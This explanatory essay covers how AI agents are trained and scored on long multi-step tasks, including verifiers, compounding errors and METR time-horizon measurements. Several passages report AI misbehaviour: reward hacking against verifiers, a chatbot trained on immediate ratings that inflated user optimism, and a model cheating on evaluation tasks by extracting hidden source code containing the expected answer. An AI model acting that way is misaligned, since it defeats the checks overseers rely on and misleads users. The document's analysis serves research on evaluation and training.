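# Real-world checks and human judgment in training AI systems on long multi-step tasks

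## Where the training signal for a long task comes from

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text that people wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it good at carrying out tasks. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of this training is now for agents, which are language models that work in steps. A step is one action through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or looking something up, together with the result. The record of all the steps in an attempt is called a trajectory.

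Training an AI system on a long task depends on a score for whether the work was right, and there are broadly two sources for that score. One is a real-world check, such as whether a program runs, whether a proof passes verification, or what an instrument measures. The other is human judgment, which can come directly from people who look at the work or from a model that imitates their judgments.

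Suppose a company gives an agent a written specification for a billing program. The program must read each customer's plan and usage, calculate the month's charge, add tax and issue an invoice. One line of the specification says to charge customers who leave mid-month for the days they used. The agent delivers the program after 500 steps. The company wants correct invoices, but it also wants a good deal that nobody wrote down. For example, the program should never double-bill a customer or count a refund as income, and the next engineer should be able to read the code. Intent is what the person who set the task wants, including what they did not write down.

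### The training loop

Training on the billing task repeats four stages. First, the model attempts the task, usually several times from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. Then a verifier, which can be a program, a person or another model, decides whether each attempt passes. This verdict becomes a reward, the number that training tries to raise. Finally, an update changes the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) and so its next attempts.

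A small calculation shows how the last two stages fit together. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the billing program, two pass, and a pass earns 1 and a fail 0. One common method compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets $A = +0.75$ and each failing one gets $-0.25$. The update makes the steps in the two passing trajectories more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. In this simplest version, all 500 steps of a trajectory get the same $A$, so if the agent made a mistake at step 40 and the program still passed, the update reinforces the mistake too.

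If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same thing happens when a grader is too severe. Alibaba's language-model team, Qwen, points out in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that a grader that marks everything low may be right about the flaws and still stall learning, because its marks no longer separate better attempts from worse ones.

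A verdict can reach the agent during the task or be used in training. During the task, the agent reads it as text. For example, at step 200 the agent runs its draft on a sample customer, sees that the total is negative, and corrects the formula at step 201. This changes only the rest of that trajectory, not the model's weights. In training, the verdict comes after step 500 as a reward, which changes the weights and therefore how the model handles later tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton count both updating weights and taking feedback into context as learning by trial and error.

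The same test run can give an agent feedback during a task and supply the reward for training, but a wrong result does more damage as a reward. An agent that reads a misleading test result at step 200 may find contradicting evidence at step 210, whereas the model has no such chance to catch a misleading reward.

### Before or after the consequences

Silver and Sutton classify rewards by when the assessment is made. A human judgment is a person's assessment of work, usually made before anyone knows its consequences. A grounded signal comes from the consequences of an action. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it has given a judgment, since nobody has baked the cake yet. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty has given a grounded signal, even though the report is subjective and comes from a person. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards because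 an agent rewarded according to raters' advance opinions can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate.

The distinction between real-world checks and human judgment is therefore not the same as the one between machines and people, although engineers often sort training methods that way. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) separates training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. This division is sensible for someone who has to build one or the other, but it has no separate category for a person who experiences the result, such as someone eating a cake, and it makes a unit test look more independent of human opinion than it is.

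Six signals that developers use, or could use, fall along the line as follows.

| Signal | An example | When the verdict comes | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | An instrument gives the strength of a new alloy | After the alloy exists | Which quantity counts |
| User's later reaction | An accountant runs the March invoices and complains | After use | Nothing formal, though expectations colour the complaint |
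| Proof checker | A program accepts a formal proof | After the proof exists | The statement to prove |
| Test suite | The billing program runs on 200 sample customers | After execution, for those customers only | The samples and the right answers |
| Expert's rating | An engineer reads the code and gives it 7 out of 10 | Before anyone uses the program | The engineer's own standards |
| Reward model's score | A model predicts the mark the engineer would give | Before use, and at second hand | The ratings from which the model learned |

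A reward model learns from human judgments to predict how people would rate new work. It is furthest from the consequences because it predicts an opinion about them. Some grounded signals are borderline cases too. Silver and Sutton include a material's strength as computed by a simulator, which can produce only the consequences contained in its builders' equations.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of a rating matters with 200 people who shopped through a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop hid the products' features, so participants had to ask the chatbot about them. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

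The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation. Its average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on a five-point scale once buyers knew the outcome. They trained another version on feedback given after a simulated outcome, and its rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly equal, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have known which chatbot was costing its customers money.

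Two things limit the result. A language model stood in for the shoppers whose feedback trained both chatbots, and no participant in the study actually owned the television. Still, the mechanism is easy to state, and Liang and colleagues state it formally. In simplified form, let $U(s)$ be how well things go for the user when the true state of the world is $s$ (the television has 8K, or it hasn't). An immediate rating follows

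$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation. A rating in hindsight follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $P$ is a source of outcomes that the conversation cannot influence. The chatbot's answers shape $b$, so training can raise the immediate rating by making users more optimistic while their purchases get no better. Nothing the chatbot writes changes $P$.

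Experts also misjudge work in advance, and their errors are larger for some kinds of work than for others. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas that experts had already rated on paper. People wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the other 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea and spent about 100 hours on it, and reviewers who did not know the idea's origin then scored the finished project. Effectiveness scores, on a ten-point scale, fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the AI ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the human ideas.

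The model is an old one. The small lead of the human ideas at the end could be due to chance, but the difference between the two falls in score is very unlikely to be (p = 0.003). This matters more for training than ordinary noise in the ratings would. Noise averages out over many attempts, but an error that favours one kind of work persists, and training would push a model towards that kind of work. The second set of scores was also human opinion, but those reviewers had experimental results in front of them.

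Trainers still need to judge some outcomes in advance. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his research at OpenAI, Leike (2024) says that there is usually a true answer, but the trainer doesn't have access to it and has to build proxies. A trainer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but Leike did not want to let an agent carry out a long trajectory just to find out whether it harmed somebody. The billing company has a milder version of the same problem, since it would rather not send wrong invoices to real customers in order to count the complaints.

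### Why a test suite is a mixed case

Running the billing program on a test customer shows what amount it calculates, but someone had to choose the customer and decide what the amount should be. Suppose a customer on a €30 monthly plan leaves at the end of 10 February. Charging for 10 of the month's 28 days gives €10.71, while a company that treats every month as 30 days would charge €10.00. Both amounts fit the specification, which is only to charge for the days used.

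If the test's author used the actual number of days in each month but the company's contracts assume 30, the test suite will reject a correct program (a false fail) and accept an incorrect one (a false pass). Running the code more times won't reveal the error, because it comes from the author's assumption.

A lot of human choice goes into building such suites in bulk. The Qwen team starts from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to shared code. Its pipeline takes a change that fixed a reported problem, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its broken state. The agent under training gets the problem report and has to write its own fix. A suite qualifies only if it fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. If it doesn't, another agent reworks it.

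That procedure shows that the original fix changes the test results, but *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that the tests may still not match the request. The team found problem reports that pointed to private Slack conversations, tests of functions unrelated to the request, and tests that required the output to include a programmer's typo.

To weed these out, the team had a model inspect each task. Measured against human labels, the model was good at judging whether the instructions were clear, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 100 as perfect) between 91 and 95. It was worse at judging whether the tests matched the instructions, with scores between 75 and 81. Spotting a mismatch requires working out both what the person wanted and what the tests cover. Defective tasks were also much more common among those a Qwen model never solved, so some of the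 apparent difficulty in a training set probably comes from bad tests.

### Three measures of a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers on three measures. Scalability is whether a verifier can produce the volume of signal that training needs without using too many resources. Faithfulness is how much of the real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay reliable on varied and hostile inputs, and as the model under training gets better at finding the verifier's weak spots.

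According to the Qwen team, most existing verifiers have only two of three properties, which are scalability, faithfulness to intent, and robustness. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Testing billing code on 200 sample invoices, for example, can't establish whether the next engineer will be able to read it. A model judge, a language model instructed to grade work, can assess the code's clarity at scale, but a model under training can learn to exploit the judge's preferences. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them to read the output of thousands of 500-step attempts.

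This is a summary of experience, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that is good on all three measures. The high rating for experts also seems too high given the study by Si and colleagues, though their raters judged plans, and a reviewer of finished code has more evidence to use.

The three measures rest on a broader claim that every verifier is a proxy for intent, meaning a measurable stand-in such as a test suite or a rating. The Qwen team gives two reasons. First, intent is incomplete, since people often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. The billing company may discover that it had a view on 30-day months only when an invoice comes out at €10.71. Second, training widens any gap between the verifier and the intent, because the model learns to earn reward in any way that works, including by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task (reward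 hacking).

The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. This seems to me the weakest of their arguments.

The theorem rules out a universal procedure, but a person or a program may still prove the property for a particular billing program. The theorem also concerns properties that someone has already stated exactly, while the difficulty with intent arises before anyone has stated it exactly.

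User feedback is also an imperfect signal, even though the user's own intent is at stake. The team regards users as the most faithful verifiers, and it collected 125,528 trajectories from engineers at its own company who worked with a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages carried no clear verdict, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive, as satisfied users mostly just ask for the next thing.

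A model extracted these verdicts from the users' messages and labeled whether each criticism was fair, because users sometimes criticize an assistant even when it did exactly what they asked. The training loop therefore also uses a stand-in here, the model's reading of the user's reaction.

### A proof of the wrong theorem

If the claim fails anywhere, it should fail in formal mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a mathematician states a theorem in code. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in a proposed proof, so no one has to choose sample cases or collect opinions.

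As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains, the Lean kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. The kernel does not establish that the statement expresses the intended problem, which depends on how people or models translate the problem into Lean.

An audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems covered 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. Automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings, but many are only warnings, and the same error can be counted more than once because the versions overlap. For 398 of the findings, the checkers produced a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

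Many of the faults come from small differences between Lean's conventions and ordinary ones. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a statement about all positive integers changes meaning if the translator forgets to exclude zero. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In other cases the translator left out part of the problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. A model can prove that version and be rewarded after doing only half the task, which is a false pass.

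The opposite error also occurs. One problem in the audit wrongly gives the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$, with $u = y - 2x$. The pair $x = 0$, $y = 1$ satisfies the equation and gives $u = 1$, but the left side of the formula is then $\sqrt{3}$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$. The source had swapped $u$ and $x$, and the correct formula is $u + x\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$. No model can prove the printed version, so every attempt in training would receive no reward.

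*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of statistical learning theory in Lean, calls a successful proof of a wrongly translated goal its most dangerous kind of failure. The three cases it describes look more like the swapped variables, because the statements were false and the agent couldn't prove them. It kept leaving a placeholder instead of a proof and proposing ever larger rewrites. The AI had passed the statements in several rounds of its own review, and a person found the fault by constructing counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when the agent repeatedly fails to prove it.

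The size of the gap depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk of a wrong translation as relatively low for these conjectures, because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. For such problems, a proof checker is still a proxy, but it comes close to doing well on all three of the Qwen team's measures, so trainers need not worry much about using it.

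In other cases, a person has to choose which formal statement of a problem to use. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Where a problem had several Lean statements, one of the paper's authors picked the one that represented it best. Another problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7. The test's format allowed only statements to prove or disprove, so the authors replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. A model could satisfy the checker by disproving one of them, without finding the number.

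*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems in Lean, sorts wrong translations by where the fault arises. The translator may misrender an exact informal text, the text may be correct but leave out detail, or the text may not say what its author meant. The billing specification's line about mid-month customers left out detail, and so, apparently, did Erdős Problem 728. AI systems solved that problem and produced a Lean proof in January 2026, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that the wording on the problem's website had been vague and that it was unclear which reading Erdős intended. The kernel could confirm the proof, but not whether it answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

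Trying to formalize a problem sometimes changes it. For example, mathematicians refined the original informal statement of Erdős Problem 978 after several attempts to write it in Lean.

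## How far a model gets without an outside check

When an agent gets no test results or reviewer comments, how far it gets depends on how often it gets a single step right and how many steps the task takes.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent writing the billing program gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step is enough to spoil the program. The chance of getting two steps right in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If $p$ is the accuracy of a single step, the chance of getting through $t$ steps without an error is

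$$P(\text{success after } t \text{ steps}) = p^t$$

Over the 500 steps of the billing task, the agent's chance of success is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, or roughly one in 150.

The same formula gives the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task ($\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$). For it to succeed four times out of five, the task can't be longer than 22 steps.

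Small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693, and the model then gets the billing program right 61% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a benchmark of short questions would show this as a gain of less than one percentage point. Progress would seem to be running out even though the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

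Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and critic of language models, used similar assumptions in a 2023 debate to argue that such models are doomed because their errors compound. The arithmetic supports both readings, and the disagreement is about how low developers can push the error rate.

The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Neither is quite true of real agents. If the agent enters the wrong tax rate at step 40 but corrects it at step 300, the program may still work, so the formula underestimates the chance of success. It overestimates that chance if the agent becomes less accurate as the work goes on.

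### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy on a simple task that only its length could make hard. They gave the model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied the plan (which word came next) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only had to carry out instructions. They never told the model whether a total was right.

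In one test, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 steps. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 steps.

The researchers also scored each step separately, counting it as right if the model correctly updated its current total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy fell on this measure too, so the decline wasn't just early errors carrying over into later totals.

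There were two likely explanations. The record of the conversation was getting longer, and models often do worse with long inputs. It was also filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers planted a chosen share of wrong totals among the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at step 100.

Even when the researchers planted no errors, accuracy at step 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the manner of what came before, so after many wrong sums they are more likely to produce another.

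Much larger models, with more than 200 billion weights, could handle the length of the task, at least up to 100 steps. They were nearly perfect at step 100 when the record of earlier steps had no errors, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning before answering kept the planted errors from affecting later accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of Qwen3 that reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length before they answer. These models' accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

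It isn't clear which part of the change caused the improvement. The training may have made the models produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. These models also drop their earlier reasoning from the record and, judging by what they wrote, did not look back at their earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to write out their reasoning still did worse when the record contained errors, so written reasoning is probably not enough by itself.

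The researchers also tested whether a model could correct its errors by checking its own work. At each step, they told it to verify its previous total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors when recalculating. Taking a majority vote among many answers at each step helped only slightly.

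Hiding old mistakes worked better. A Gemma3 model kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent steps. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total from its earlier steps. It would work less well for the billing task, where a decision at step 20 may still matter at step 450.

In a separate test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none managed more than about six words, including two models with more than 600 billion weights. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per addition. These results are for 2025 models and count additions within a single answer, which are much smaller than an agent's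 steps.

Adding numbers is much simpler than writing software, so for more realistic evidence, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages depend on the researchers' reading of each case, and an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach. The planted errors give much stronger evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, but only for the addition task.

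### Bad decisions early in the plan

An agent usually has to make its own plan, and some decisions in a plan matter far more than others. Suppose the billing agent decides at step 5 to store only each customer's current subscription. Even if it carries out the next hundred steps perfectly, the program can't correctly charge a customer who switched subscriptions on the 10th.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on questions whose answers lie several links away in a network of facts. At each step the agent chooses which link to follow, and the researchers made sure a correct path existed. They kept the model fixed, by default the small LLaMA 3.1 8B, and varied only how it chose. One version took the link with the best immediate score. Another kept several paths open but ranked them by the same scores (beam search). A third tried out what would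 follow from each link before choosing (lookahead).

The version that took the best-looking link quickly lost accuracy as the path got longer. It usually left the correct path within the first few decisions and rarely got back. Beam search delayed the error but didn't prevent it, while lookahead made errors later and recovered from them more often.

The researchers then made every version start with a correct link, and the differences in performance disappeared. When they instead made every version start with a link that looked good but led nowhere useful, all of them failed. Most of the difference therefore came from the first decision, even though each version used the same method for its later decisions.

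Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing actions by their immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose action $a$ has a higher immediate score than action $b$. One can construct a task in which nothing after $a$ earns any reward, while $b$ leads to a reward of $M$, for any $M$. An agent that picks $a$ gets 0, but looking one step further would have led it to pick $b$.

This is a worst case, and it provides little evidence of how often real tasks are built that way. The paper also treats step-by-step reasoning as equivalent to taking the best immediate score, which underestimates a model that reasons through consequences before it acts. In the experiments, lookahead could use the consequences of each move and a score for them in advance, which a real agent may not have. The billing agent, for example, would have to predict that somebody will eventually switch plans mid-month.

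The result does show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may still fail most tasks if the other 1% tends to include the decisions that everything else depends on.

### Measuring reach in human hours

Counting steps is awkward on realistic tasks, since one agent may do in a single command what another does in ten. The most widely used measure is instead the time a person would need. It comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the nonprofit METR publishes results for new models.

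METR hires professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

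A 12-hour horizon means that the agent can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, as one of the measure's main authors explains in a January post for METR (2026). The agent itself usually does the work in much less time.

METR's agents still get feedback as they work. They have tools and can take many steps, so they can run their code, read the error message and try again. In the adding experiment, by contrast, the model never found out that a total was wrong. METR's figures therefore measure how far an agent gets without human help but with feedback from its tools. An agent would presumably get less far if it had to write all its code without running any of it, but the figures don't measure that.

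### Whether the failure rate stays constant

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, applied the compounding argument to METR's early results. He replaced steps with minutes of human time and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

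$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, works like a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon one seventieth. Ord could check only the 80% prediction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close to the predicted third given the noise.

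He took the good fit as a hint that long tasks have many parts that must all go right, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate on those was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a formula that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

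$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa$ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's model. When it is below 1, the failure rate declines over time, so an agent that got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but their $\kappa$ did not clearly improve.

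Ord accepted the result within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's value was significantly below 1, not because the formula fit better, since adding a parameter never makes the fit worse. He puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6.

The two formulas agree at the 50% horizon and differ on both sides of it. The success rates below follow from them directly.

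| Length of task | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Declining rate, typical agent (κ = 0.6) | Declining rate, humans (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So for the same 50% horizon, an agent with a declining failure rate is more reliable on very long tasks than one with a constant rate, but less reliable on short ones. The loss on short tasks is considerable for someone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 37 seconds if $\kappa$ were 0.6.

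Nobody knows whether Hamilton's curve or METR's logistic curve is more accurate at the 99% level. They fit about equally well, each doing better for seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared, but Ord notes that Hamilton's puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's implies. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

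The adding experiment, in which models got worse as they went on, varied only the length of a uniform task. METR's longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in more than length, so Hamilton's result may not contradict the experiment, though it seems to. The data show whether an agent succeeded but not when it went wrong, so Hamilton inferred the decline in the failure rate by comparing tasks.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord warned in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a constant 2% chance on the other half. It succeeds on 62% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would imply 15% success at four hours, but the agent actually succeeds on 40% because it still does well on the easy half. Anyone who fitted one curve to all the tasks would find a declining failure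 rate, even though the agent never became more reliable during any of them.

In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, all six attempts would have the same result on only one task in 32. Much of the drop in success on longer tasks therefore comes from tasks an agent can't do at all, and less of it comes from bad luck at some step along the way.

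The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant failure rate per minute can't be right between 2 and 30 minutes, because it would turn a 95% success rate at 2 minutes into 46% at 30 minutes.

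### The latest time horizons

Measured horizons have grown very fast. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't to locate its horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% horizon. If an agent's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be just under 4 hours with the constant rate and just under 2 hours with a $\kappa$ of 0.6.

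As agents run out of tasks they can't do, choices in the analysis have more effect on their measured horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

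OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure, because it cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same standard setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating resembles the reward hacking that training can produce. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

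*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November with results on work relevant to AI research. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

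Success rates on real work are lower than the time horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol already had an even chance of completing 11-hour tasks in June.

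In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. He is right that the chart can't stand in for real work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while research tasks often depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

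However, part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and a job that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an experienced researcher at OpenAI only two. The two sets of figures could therefore differ even if the agents were equally capable.

In OpenAI's figures, success on real research tasks falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would become about 21% on the longer ones, but OpenAI reports 35%. The March figures show the same pattern, with 5% expected and 13% reported. Here too, though, the longer tasks may be of a different kind, and success varies with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing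 code for the systems that serve its models.

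## How checks along the way extend the reach, and what running code adds

If nobody checks the billing program until the end, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a one in 150 chance of delivering a correct program. The company could throw away each failed program and have the agent start again, but the agent would need about 76,000 steps on average to produce a correct one, far more than if someone checked the work partway through.

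### A check every 50 steps

Suppose that after every 50 steps a check decides whether the latest segment is right. If it is, the agent goes on. If not, the agent discards the segment and redoes those 50 steps. The chance of getting a segment right is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$, so with a perfect check the agent needs $1/0.605 \approx 1.65$ attempts per segment. The ten segments then take on average

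$$\frac{10 \times 50}{0.605} \approx 826 \text{ steps}$$

The agent does about two-thirds more work than an error-free run would take, and the finished program is always correct. Checking saves work because an error now destroys 50 steps instead of 500. Checking every ten steps would lower the average to 553 steps, but it would require at least 50 checks, each of which takes computing time or a reviewer's time.

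Real checks make mistakes. Let $q$ be the chance that a segment is right, $f$ the share of wrong segments that the check accepts (false passes), and $g$ the share of right segments that it rejects (false fails). Among the segments that the check accepts, the share that are right is

$$\frac{q(1-g)}{q(1-g)+(1-q)f}$$

If the check accepts 10% of wrong segments and never rejects a right one, the chance that an accepted segment is right is $0.605/(0.605+0.0395) \approx 0.939$. The chance that all ten accepted segments are right is $0.939^{10}$, or about 53%.

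| Check after each segment | Average steps | Chance that the program is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.7% |
| Perfect | 826 | 100% |
| Accepts 1% of wrong segments | 821 | 94% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong segments | 776 | 53% |
| Rejects 10% of right segments | 918 | 100% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong and rejects 10% of right segments | 856 | 50% |

The false-pass rate therefore limits the length of the tasks the agent can complete. The agent can redo a segment that the check rejects, but a wrong segment that passes stays in the program. The agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 550 steps when the false-pass rate is 10%, and one of about 5,300 steps when the rate is 1%.

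False fails mostly add time. Rejecting one right segment in ten adds 92 steps to the average but doesn't harm the program unless the check also has false passes. In that case, every unnecessary retry gives a wrong segment another chance to get through.

This holds only if the false fails are random. If the company's contracts assume 30-day months but the test expects €10.71 for the customer who left on 10 February, the correct formula fails every time. The agent then gets stuck, or it keeps trying until it finds a wrong formula that passes.

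The arithmetic depends on two other optimistic assumptions. The first is that each new attempt has the same 60.5% chance of success, but an agent that has misunderstood something may fail the same segment repeatedly. The second is that a check can detect an error at the end of the segment that contains it. If the agent decides at step 5 to store only each customer's current subscription, the program will work for every test customer who never switches, so a check at the end of that segment may miss the error.

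### A million steps without an error

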